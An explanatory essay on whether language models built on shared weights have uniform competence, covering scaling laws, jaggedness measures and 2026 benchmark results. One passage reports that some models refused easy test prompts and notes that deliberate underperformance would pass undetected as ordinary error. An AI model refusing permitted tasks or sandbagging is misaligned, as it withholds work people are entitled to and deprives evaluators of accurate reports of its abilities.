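# Can a general-purpose language model be good at some tasks and poor at others? Shared weights, scaling laws and uneven competence

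## The argument that shared weights make competence uniform

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, such as a question or half-finished code, it predicts which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the process with the longer passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People use a single model to translate contracts, fix software, check proofs and plan holidays, jobs that once needed separate programs. The model does all of them with the same very large set of numbers, called its weights.

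Some people infer that because a model uses the same weights for every task, from mathematics to scheduling, its abilities must all be at about the same level. Scaling laws, which describe how a model's average error falls as it grows, seem to support this. The inference is partly right, but it combines claims that need different kinds of evidence, and a simple example refutes its strongest form.

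### Weights, training and loss

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how each unit calculates an activation value from the values it receives and passes the result on, until the signal reaches the output units. A weight is the strength of one connection. Activity in one unit raises activity in the next if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. A language model's final output is a list of probabilities, one for each token that could come next.

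An automated training process sets the weights. As Trott explains in *How a model got its weights*, training typically starts from a random configuration, so the first predictions are worthless. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the loop that follows. The network reads a sequence of real text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. A formula turns those probabilities into a single number, the loss, which measures how badly the network predicted the text. The backpropagation algorithm then calculates how to change each weight slightly to make the real text more probable. The training program makes these changes and moves on to more text.

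Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, works through the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the network the first three words and look up the probability p that it assigned to "chocolate". The penalty is −ln p. A probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69, a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6, and complete certainty in the right token costs nothing. Averaging the penalty over all T tokens of a text gives the loss:

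loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t, given all earlier tokens)

A lower loss is better, but Raschka points out that loss measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks. The two are still connected, because the training text contains recipes, court rulings, football results and worked equations, and a network can lower its loss by getting better at predicting any of them.

Developers call this first stage pretraining. In the later stages, post-training, they adjust the same weights further with example answers and rewards. Once training ends the weights stay fixed. A request for a sonnet and a request for a tax calculation then pass through the same network, and only the input differs. (Many recent models switch on only some of their weights for each token, which weakens the point a little without giving each task a program of its own.)

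### Distributed representation and modules

Every task uses the same weights, but those weights could store what a model has learned in different ways. Connectionists, who modelled the mind with networks of simple units, worked out one answer in the 1980s. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts two schemes. In a local representation, each unit stands for one thing, so there is one unit for chimpanzees and another for onions. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity across many units stands for each thing, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Each connection also helps to store many patterns, so no single place in the network holds a particular memory.

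Suppose such a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training changes the connections that the chimpanzee pattern uses. The gorilla pattern is similar and uses many of the same connections, so the network's predictions about gorillas also change, even without training on gorillas. The training affects unrelated items much less. The network stores a new item by changing many weights very slightly, and for an unrelated pattern some of those changes help and others hurt, so they mostly cancel out. Even in this founding account, then, learning one thing can have little effect on another that shares the same weights.

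Distributed representation is usually contrasted with modules, which are parts of a system that each do one job and that an engineer could remove without affecting the others. Hinton and colleagues thought people often mistakenly assumed that distributed representation rules out modules. They described their representations as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". They expected a system to need different modules for things as different as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module.

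### The argument and its three conclusions

Finally, the argument relies on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs that describe how loss falls as developers increase the number of weights, the amount of training text or the computation. Loss falls regularly enough that developers can use small runs to forecast the loss of a much larger one. The argument goes as follows.

1. A language model performs all its tasks with the same weights.
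2. What it has learned lies spread over those weights and not in separate modules.
3. As models grow, their error falls smoothly and predictably.
4. Therefore a model's competence is roughly uniform across tasks.

The premise about shared weights is close to a plain description of the model. How widely knowledge spreads across those weights is an empirical question, and connectionists themselves took a mixed view of it. The scaling premise concerns the average loss over a large body of text, which can fall even if the loss on some of that text stays the same. Even if all these premises are true, the conclusion still depends on the assumption that the weights have absorbed everything equally well.

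"Uniform" is also ambiguous. It may mean only that when a model or its successor gets better at one task, it tends to get better at others. Researchers can check this against the scores of many models on many tests. If it is true, a new release should score higher than its predecessor on most tests, and models that do well in law exams should tend to do well in chemistry. To find out whether shared training is the cause, researchers can train a network on one task and test it on another.

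The claim that a model is about as good at one task as at another is stronger than the claim that it improves at both, and rising scores cannot establish it. A model that goes from 80 to 90 percent on one test and from 10 to 20 percent on another has improved on both but still scores much higher on the first. To show that a model is equally good at different tasks, researchers first have to measure its performance on a common scale.

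A further claim, inseparability, is that one ability cannot be weakened or left out without harming the rest. Observing finished models does little to test this, so researchers have to keep a subject out of the training text, or delete or retrain part of the network, and then test the model's other abilities.

In published measurements, AI abilities improve together without reaching the same level. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for each of several AI systems. Systems that are stronger in one area tend to be stronger in the others, but planning remains weaker than language. Language and general knowledge are among the strongest abilities and action planning is among the weakest, an ordering that largely persists across systems.

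### Who has argued for it

Most published statements make only the milder claims. In February 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the generality of the coming GPT-5 would make it "a little bit better at everything", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is better at everything across the board*. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic and helped to document scaling laws, describes them in *The Adolescence of Technology* as the observation that models given more computation and more training tasks become "predictably better at essentially every cognitive skill" that researchers can test. Both men describe improvement across skills, which does not imply that a model is equally good at all of them.

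OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), comes closer to the argument's premises in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He writes that the AI techniques that seem aimed at specific capabilities mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training one predictor on a very large body of data. He proposes the predictor's loss as a measure that developers could share. But a model whose abilities come from one source can still be strong in one and weak in another, and a loss figure covers only the text it was measured on. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's published series comes from a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the measure but objects that it leaves out post-training. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky,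 a long-standing writer on AI risk, who observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which level of loss.

The fairest weak version of the argument comes from Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), who would like to build narrow systems. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, they remark that the most competent systems in any one domain are general systems, relatively competent in every domain. The best models at mathematics and coding can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. One possible reason they offer is that broad training may sometimes be the practical way to produce a narrow skill. On an artificial puzzle, 27 of 40 small networks learned a composite task when the training data also included its simpler components, while none of 40 learned it from composite examples alone. However, they call the puzzle "fairly contrived" and mention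 self-driving cars, which need no broad corpus of text. The pattern also partly reflects habit, since developers who want a specialized model usually start from a general one. A system that is relatively competent in every domain can still be much better at some tasks than others.

Beren Millidge goes further in a blog post that he presents as a musing. He writes that people have talents and blind spots, whereas AI models are "universally plastic" and, given a broad range of data, learn each part according to how frequent and how inherently unpredictable it is. On this view, a model can still be better at mathematics than at art, but only because of its data. Millidge adds that he has not systematically studied whether chance alone gives models talents. A small piece of evidence suggests that it can. In *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly*, vatsal0 reports that whether a model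 from the Pythia family could complete a repeated string of numbers depended heavily on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. Larger models were more likely to succeed. Copying numbers is a much narrower skill than a talent for music, but the result counts against the idea that data and size alone determine what a model can do.

The best-known expression of the idea that a model is equally competent at everything may be a graph by Leopold Aschenbrenner. It plots computation against a single scale on which GPT-2 is a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 a smart high-school student, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. Such a scale makes most sense if one grade can describe a whole model. In her talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, uses the graph as her clearest example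 of the view that AI's unevenness will fade. She doubts that the unevenness will go away soon, partly because some tasks are much easier to check than others and so easier to train with rewards, though she allows that the people she disagrees with may turn out to be right. They are predicting how AI will develop, and their prediction does not depend on the argument from shared weights.

### A network that adds and guesses

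Suppose we train one network on equal numbers of two kinds of line. One kind is a sum with its correct answer, such as 348 + 275 = 623. The other gives the capital of an invented country, such as "the capital of Ostrenia is Velk". Each capital is drawn at random from a list of 1,000 invented names, and no country appears twice. Every line passes through the same weights and adjusts them. Suppose also that the network is large enough, and sees enough sums, to learn the procedure for addition.

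When tested on new sums and new countries, the model gets the sums right but names the right capital only about once in a thousand times. No amount of training could improve its score on the capitals, because the draw for a new country is unrelated to anything in the training lines.

All three premises can hold here. The weights are the same for both tasks, and we can assume that everything the network has learned is spread over them as evenly as we like. Its error can also fall smoothly with size. On new capitals, a network of any size can do no better than give each of the 1,000 names the same probability, which results in a loss of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 per answer (counting a name as one token). If the loss on new sums falls steadily towards zero as the network grows, the average loss over the two kinds of answer falls steadily towards about 3.5. On a graph this would look like general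 progress, although the network improves only at addition.

So the premises do not entail that a model is equally good at every task. They also do not guarantee that every pair of tasks improves together, since the larger network adds better but guesses no better. The example is less conclusive about whether abilities can be separated. A network trained only on sums would presumably add just as well, so learning to add does not depend on learning the capitals. Whether an engineer could later remove addition from the mixed network is a separate question.

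Someone who believes in uniform competence will object that the test is unfair because nobody could know the answers. The objection is reasonable, but it changes the claim to say that a model will be equally good at tasks that its training data make equally learnable. That claim is as much about data as about weights, and it is close to Millidge's.

Many facts in ordinary text are arbitrary, though less so than lottery results. No rule can produce a stranger's birthday or a shop's street number, so each such fact has to appear in a model's training data, probably more than once. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a result by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala that a language model with statistically well-calibrated probabilities must make false statements about rare facts at some minimum rate. Hinton and colleagues had already noted that distributed representations make it hard to store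 many arbitrary associations temporarily.

The example cannot show how often realistic training produces gaps like this, or how wide they are. Arithmetic and a lottery have almost nothing in common, whereas law and history share vocabulary, facts and habits of reasoning. Training on a large part of the internet could therefore have brought most abilities to about the same level, and only measurement can show whether it did.

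### Good and poor by what yardstick

Measurement in turn needs a standard for "good" and "poor", and the result depends on the standard chosen. In the example of the invented capitals, the network is very poor at capitals compared with a person who owns an atlas of those countries. But it matches the best guess anyone could make from the training lines on both tasks, so its competence is even by that standard.

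Raw percentages will not do as a standard, since 60 percent on a hard test may be more impressive than 90 percent on an easy one. The usual choice is human performance. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, make it precise. For each task they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, the typical spread between people:

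z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

Their worked example uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that newer ones have since replaced. On a mathematics contest it scored 13.2, well above the human average of 6.24. The standard deviation was 3.5, so z is 1.99. On a test of visual puzzles it scored 41 percent, below the human average of 64.2 percent. The standard deviation there was 22.8, so z is −1.02. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, did better on both tests, with z values of 2.29 and 0.47, and the gap between them was smaller. Morris and colleagues offer the figures only to illustrate the method, and two tests are too few to describe a model.

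The method also uses inconsistent baselines. The mathematics figure compares the model with experts, while the puzzle figure compares it with people in general. Using ordinary adults for both would presumably have widened the gap. Morris and colleagues measure models against groups of people because they note that people are uneven too, and they call a model smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match the human ones. They also suggest capping z, for instance at 3, so that extreme scores do not dominate the result. With that cap, a model far better than people at every task would count as perfectly smooth, however much its lead varied between tasks.

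Comparing a model with other models instead can hide the same weakness. If every system on the market plans badly, one that plans as badly as its rivals looks normal. This comparison helps a buyer choose between products, but not decide whether to let a model do the planning.

Whether a model is good or poor at a task has to be judged by its usefulness, which depends on how much error is acceptable and on the value of the work. Most firms would consider a model poor at bookkeeping if it got one invoice in twenty wrong, but a model that produced only one bad idea in twenty would be unusually good for brainstorming.

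## How uneven current models are

In tests published in 2026, the strongest models did far better than most people at some tasks and far worse at others. Their most striking successes are in mathematics. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. It concerns how sharply waves can focus. A wave may form an extreme peak for an instant, but its average focusing over a stretch of time is much weaker. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the related Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025, according to 爱范儿's *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026). OpenAI's proof settles both conjectures in every dimension. The models produced it on 18 October, and a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof, followed the next day, according to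 InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026).

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. He made the proof with Claude, and it is about 17 million lines of Lean code long. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that the Lean community checked the code and announced its "full confidence" in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

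Few people use a model under such conditions. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta Magazine's report that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude with expert advice, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof therefore partly reflects Alpöge's contribution. The model also had to succeed only once, since Lean rejects failed proofs. Most everyday work has no such check, so a clean test of unevenness would give one model both proofs and everyday tasks under the same conditions.

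### Tracing ropes and counting loops

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, built a test called ActiveVision from pictures that nobody can take in at a glance. It has 17 kinds of task in three groups. Some require scanning the whole picture, such as counting the closed loops in a tangle of rope. Others require following a line, such as tracing a rope through its crossings and listing the labels along the way. The rest require close comparison, such as counting the fabric patches whose outline matches a template. For each picture, a program first draws random shapes and paths, so the researchers know the right answer. An image generator then redraws the scene as a realistic photograph. Because the shapes are random, a short description loses the details that the question depends on, so a viewer has to keep looking back at the picture.

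In July 2026 Zhang and colleagues tested six models on 17 tasks, with five pictures for each task, and counted only exact answers as correct. GPT-5.5 did best, with 9 of 85 correct (10.6 percent), but it got every picture wrong on 11 of the tasks. Claude Fable 5, which then led most rankings in reasoning and coding, got 3 right (3.5 percent). Three people averaged 96.1 percent and took about half a minute per picture.

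More reasoning barely helped GPT-5.5, whose score rose from 2.4 percent with no reasoning to 10.6 percent at its highest setting, while the cost per picture rose nearly a hundredfold. Without reasoning, it scored 2.4 percent whether or not it received the picture. The models undercounted, and missed a larger share in more crowded scenes. When tracing a path, they usually went wrong within the first two steps. When asked to find differences between two panels, GPT-5.5 missed every real difference at its three highest reasoning settings.

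The test is small, so a gap of a few items between two models means little. Exact scoring gives no credit for a count that is off by one, the pictures are synthetic, and Zhang and colleagues chose tasks at which they expected models to struggle. These limitations don't come close to explaining a difference between 10 and 96 percent, because the people tested saw the same pictures and were scored the same way. A more important limitation is that the scores describe the models of mid-2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer ones since July.

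### Consistency on elementary tasks

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from November, covers those newer models and combines text with pictures. It measures how often models fail at things that most people find easy. One prompt shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Other prompts involve sorting lists, following simple rules or noticing that a question rests on a false premise.

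The 544 prompts form 136 families of four. The prompts in a family test the same skill with small changes, such as different names or a different layout. Each model answered every prompt six times. From the number of correct answers, c, Kelly and colleagues calculate the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct:

all-four score = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A model that gets a prompt right five times out of six scores 5/15, or one third, although its ordinary accuracy on that prompt is 83 percent. The family score is the product of its four prompt scores, which is the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16. This measure is severe, since a model with five correct answers out of six on every prompt in a family would score about 1 percent.

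The table gives percentages for eight of the 18 models, each at its highest tested reasoning setting. The last two columns break down the 16-out-of-16 score by type of task.

| Model | Single attempt | 16 out of 16 | Mathematical and rule-following tasks | Vision tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 98.3 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 97.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 97.5 | 69.9 |
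| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 83.3 | 62.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 | 75.2 | 51.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6 | 41.6 | 70.3 | 26.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 25.6 | 30.0 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 18.6 | 46.5 | 4.1 |

Within each company's range, the larger models are generally more consistent than the small, fast ones. But Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon does better than its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, and Claude Opus 5.5 falls slightly behind the lower-tier Claude Sonnet 5.5. All eight models in the table do worse on vision than on mathematical and rule-following tasks. The difference is almost 28 points for Gemini 4 Carbon and 44 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

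This is good evidence that a model's ability is not equal across tasks, because it compares the model's performance on different tasks under the same conditions, and the tasks are all meant to be easy. It is weaker evidence about everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of the models they used to write the test had failed, so the set overstates how often models fail at simple things. Most of the models in the final results came out later than those models, which reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it.

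The test shows that models are inconsistent at elementary tasks, but not that they are less consistent than people. On the 136 original prompts that remained in the test, individual people were right 90.8 percent of the time, which is lower than the single-attempt accuracy of the best models. Nobody measured whether people would be right 16 times out of 16. If their errors were independent, a person with 90.8 percent accuracy would get all 16 right about one time in five.

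### Four explanations for a low score

A model may score badly because it lacks the ability, because it has the ability but uses it unreliably, because the input format or a lack of tools gets in the way, or because it declines the task or holds back. The cause matters in arguments about weights. If Claude Fable 5 can trace a rope but rarely does so, its weights already contain the skill, and the low score reflects how the model draws on it.

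Repeated attempts help separate a missing ability from an unreliable one. Kelly and colleagues conclude that frontier models rarely lack the underlying capability, since the best ones get at least one correct answer in essentially every family. That standard is generous, because one success on any of four prompts counts for the whole family. Results for single prompts are more mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra has on average a 97.9 percent chance of at least one correct answer in four attempts, and a 97.5 percent chance of four correct answers. It is very consistent, but it gets about 2 percent of prompts wrong nearly every time. For GPT-6 Luna the two figures are 85.4 and 60.9 percent, so many of its failures are due to inconsistency. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall in the 16-out-of-16 score comes from prompts that a model never answered correctly in six attempts.

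A model can get a prompt wrong every time without lacking the skill it tests. Among the 12 best models, most of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four prompts. Different models also tended to fail the same prompt. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers to the other three prompts combined. Such a model can usually do the task but fails because of some detail in one picture or wording.

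Changing the set-up can show whether the input or the tools are the obstacle. Zhang and colleagues let three models write and run code to analyse the pictures. Claude Fable 5 rose from 3.5 to 50.6 percent, GPT-5.5 reached 37.6 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 24.7 percent. Each model's weights were unchanged, so scores depend on the whole system and not only on the weights. But code helped most with comparing shapes, which a program can measure. On the path-tracing tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 1 picture out of 25 and Claude Fable 5 solved 10, and no model counted the tangled loops correctly. The models also failed to notice when their code had misread a shadow or a crack between cobblestones, although a person could have seen the mistake by glancing at the image the code produced. These failures suggest that much of the original weakness is visual.

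Sometimes a model does poorly only because of how it was set up for the test, and the result understates its ability. OpenAI found that two settings in its programming interface, one that retains the model's earlier reasoning and one that condenses a long session, improved GPT-5.6's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, use statistics to distinguish models that lack an ability from models that have it but use it poorly. They recorded 15 models' scores on seven kinds of benchmark, including knowledge and reasoning. They then graded how each model handled simulated banking requests: whether it planned the steps in a workable order, chose the right action, recovered from errors and stopped at the right moment. To predict how well each model should do given its benchmark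 scores, they used a formula fitted to other companies' models, then compared the prediction with the actual result. Claude models tended to do better than predicted, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had similar scores on the reasoning benchmarks (70.6 and 69.7), but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 39.7 on choosing actions, while GPT-5.5 scored 54.1.

Such a shortfall could mean that the model fails to use an ability it has, or equally that it lacks some other ability the seven benchmarks do not cover. Fifteen models are also few for a formula with seven inputs. Still, the study shows that a model can score well on benchmarks and execute tasks clumsily, and it helps identify where the clumsiness occurs.

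Refusals are easy to spot, and Kelly and colleagues count them separately. In their test, 95 percent of failed answers were wrong, 3 percent were refusals, and the rest were technical failures. Only Anthropic's models refused. Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 1.6 percent of attempts, which lowered its 16-out-of-16 score from 67.4 to 63.0 percent. Deliberately wrong answers are much harder to detect because they look like any other wrong answer. Kelly and colleagues' method would count them as ordinary errors, and comparing a model's score with and without tools would not expose them either. Both methods can show what models did, but inferring what they could have done requires assuming that they were trying.

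### The term "jagged" and a measure for it

Researchers usually call this pattern of strengths and weaknesses jagged. The word became popular through a 2023 field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which found that AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. They called this a "jagged technological frontier". In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote of "jagged intelligence", applying the word to the model itself rather than to the boundary between tasks.

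People noticed this unevenness before there was a word for it. Morris and colleagues trace the observation to Hans Moravec, who noted in 1988 that high-level reasoning takes computers much less computation than low-level perception. They also point to GPT-3, which in 2020 did well on complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. Today's models are still weak at low-level perception, but their trouble with simple arithmetic is largely gone.

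Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, also condense a model's z values, its distances from the human average on each task, into a single jaggedness index J. It is the standard deviation of those values over N tasks:

J = √[(1/N) × Σ (z for each task − average z)²]

A model that is equally far above or below people on every task has a J of zero, and J grows as those distances vary more from task to task. In the paper's two-task illustration, J falls from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro.

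J depends heavily on the list of tasks. Morris and colleagues discuss basing the list on the mental abilities that psychologists distinguish, on practical skills such as coding, or on the work people actually use AI for. A model could look smooth on one list and jagged on another. The cap they suggest on extreme z values causes problems at the low end as well as the high end. On ActiveVision, the three people's scores differed by only a few points, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. Claude Fable 5 is therefore more than 50 standard deviations below the human average without tools and about 25 below with them. A cap at −3 would give both results the same value, so the index would not change even though the model's score rises from 3.5 to 50.6 percent with tools.

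### Why the unevenness is hard to map

Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, that models' abilities really are uneven and that current tests describe this unevenness badly. In people, she writes, one skill often predicts similar skills, so an examiner can test a few and infer the rest, but she argues that this inference fails for AI. One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and the added detail is that five of them were smaller than average. All the models they tested in 2025 did substantially worse on the altered problems.

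She gives several reasons why benchmarks mislead. The questions, or very similar ones, may have been in the training data. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training ended and much worse on later ones. Most benchmarks measure accuracy but not how small changes in wording affect a model's answers. A system can also be right for the wrong reason. An image classifier from 2018 was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors had often placed one beside malignant lesions. Finally, exams written for people are designed for candidates who have not memorized a large part of the internet.

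Most of her examples involve models that developers have since replaced, so they are poor evidence of how large the problem is at the end of 2026. The results of Kelly and colleagues suggest that a milder form of it remains. In about 8 percent of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle and ignored the altered detail, or accepted a false premise. Failing one prompt was also only a weak predictor of failing others in the same family, so finding one failure doesn't help much in finding the next. Mitchell's claim about related skills is harder to reconcile with the tendency of models' scores on different benchmarks to rise together (discussed in the next section). Both can be true, because average scores can be correlated even when many results on individual questions are unexpected.

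Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, shows with a mathematical model how a steadily improving system can keep surprising its users. He places all tasks along a line, so that similar tasks are close together. At scattered points on the line the AI knows the right answer. Anywhere else it has to estimate from the nearest known points on either side, a and b, and the expected squared error at a task x is

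error = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. It averages L/6 over a gap of length L, so wider gaps have a larger average error.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. If the spans between them alternate between 2 and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge covers 80 percent of the distance on the long spans, so at a random point on the walk they are on a span that averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. The effect is stronger when the known points are scattered randomly, because a randomly chosen task then falls in a gap that is on average twice as long as the typical gap. With λ known points per unit of length, the expected error is 1/(3λ), twice the expected error in a gap of typical length.

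In this model, scaling means adding known points. Doubling λ halves the average error, which is the kind of smooth, predictable improvement that scaling laws describe. The relative pattern stays the same. On a bridge with twice as many pylons, the spans are 1 and 4 metres long, and the walker still spends 80 percent of the time on the longer ones. Average error can therefore fall smoothly while competence stays uneven, as in the network that learned addition but could only guess at capitals.

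It proves less about real models, because the pattern persists only on the assumption that new points arrive at random. Developers who look for weak spots and add training data there would even out the gaps, and Gans treats such regularity as a separate kind of improvement. Also, only the relative unevenness persists. A walker who considers any span under 6 metres safe could not trust the original bridge, but can cross the denser one without checking each span. For a user with a fixed tolerance for error, enough scaling would remove the problem even if the ratio between good and bad regions never changed.

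Until then, it matters whether users can tell where the gaps are. In Gans's model, a user who cannot see the gaps should adopt the AI only if its average error is within the tolerance. A user who can see them benefits from any AI, however patchy, by relying on it near the known points and doing the rest without it. Users learn where those points are through experience, and Gans shows that this can be slow when tasks vary in many ways at once.

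### A human yardstick

One reply to this is that models look jagged only in comparison with people. Morris and colleagues themselves call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". People can follow a rope through a tangle but can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, which would look just as odd to a computer-like observer. Across 19 types of elementary task, Kelly and colleagues found that those harder for people tended to be easier for models (a rank correlation of −0.64). People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models.

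The reply is right that a model's abilities are uneven only relative to some measure of difficulty. It also explains why the failures are so surprising, since people judge a task's difficulty by how hard it is for them, which is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. But the claim that models are equally good at everything also depends on a measure of difficulty, and it is false by the human measure, which its supporters normally have in mind. Some of the evidence doesn't depend on a comparison with people. A model that answers the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next is inconsistent by any measure of difficulty.

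### Whether the gaps are closing

Particular gaps can close quickly. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best of these models still fails on more than half of the projects, but a list of things that models cannot do may be out of date within a year.

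Vision has improved in a similar way. On the elementary tasks of Kelly and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 answers right in 30.5 percent of vision families and 70.8 percent of mathematical and rule-following ones. Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 62.4 and 83.3 percent, which narrowed the gap from 40 points to 21. The gap narrowed from about 19 points to 8 between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Part of the narrowing is inevitable because a score near 100 percent has little room to rise, but the vision scores also rose a great deal.

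*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a similar trend in older results, with human advantages shrinking benchmark by benchmark. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, experts scored 65 percent and the best model 39 percent, but models passed the experts within about a year. The review also reports that on a set of AI research tasks, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. Those agents are now old, so the figures are mainly useful as an example of how the result of a comparison can depend on the conditions.

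New tests cannot settle whether models are becoming more even overall, because researchers usually design them around what current models do badly. Kelly and colleagues discarded prompts that none of their initial models failed, so their test was bound to find weaknesses. They expect to need harder prompts as models improve. A fairer measure would follow many models over several years on tasks chosen for their importance to people, without first checking which ones the models failed.

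## Why scores on different tests rise together

The best evidence for uniform competence is that models that do well on one test usually do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects test results, compared how models ranked on each pair of its benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.73, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was only a little higher for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding (0.79), than for benchmarks in different categories (0.68).

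Psychologists have known of a similar pattern in people for more than a century, and researchers now analyze models with the methods psychologists developed to study it.

### From a table of scores to a general factor

In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single quantity, g or general intelligence, explains this. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates two meanings of g. The first is the statistical fact that scores on different tests rise together, so a single number can summarise much of the difference between people. The second is the theory that they rise together because every test draws on one mental capacity. The fact is well established, but psychologists still dispute the theory. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that the same pattern could arise if each test drew on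 many small abilities and different tests shared some of them.

To look for the pattern in language models, researchers treat the models as the people taking the tests. They draw up a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, then convert every column to z values, this time using the average and standard deviation of the models themselves and not of people. Over N models, the correlation between tests A and B is

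r = (1/N) × Σ (z on A × z on B)

A model adds to r, the correlation between two tests, if it scores above average on both or below average on both, and subtracts from r if it scores above average on one and below average on the other. A correlation matrix lists r for every pair of tests, so a matrix for twelve tests covers 66 pairs.

Principal component analysis then looks for the one number per model that best summarises the table. It gives each test a weight, adds up each model's weighted z values, and chooses the weights that make these totals differ as much as possible from model to model. The totals are the first component, and its share of the variance is the fraction of all the differences in the table that it captures. If every pair among K tests has the same correlation r, that share is

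share = [1 + (K − 1) × r] / K

When four tests all correlate at 0.9, the first component explains 92.5 percent of the variance. It still explains 25 percent when the four tests are unrelated, because each test contributes a quarter of the variance. The percentage therefore means little without the number of tests, and using fewer tests makes the first component look stronger. To decide whether further components are real, researchers usually run the same analysis on random numbers and keep only the components larger than the random ones.

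Factor analysis is a similar method that first excludes the part of each score that no other test shares. If one dimension accounts for most of the remaining, shared variation, researchers call it a general factor.

### How strong the factor is

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) applied these methods to 591 models from a public leaderboard and 12 tests of mathematics, reading, commonsense reasoning and specialist knowledge. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73, compared with the usual 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variance in the models' scores, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people.

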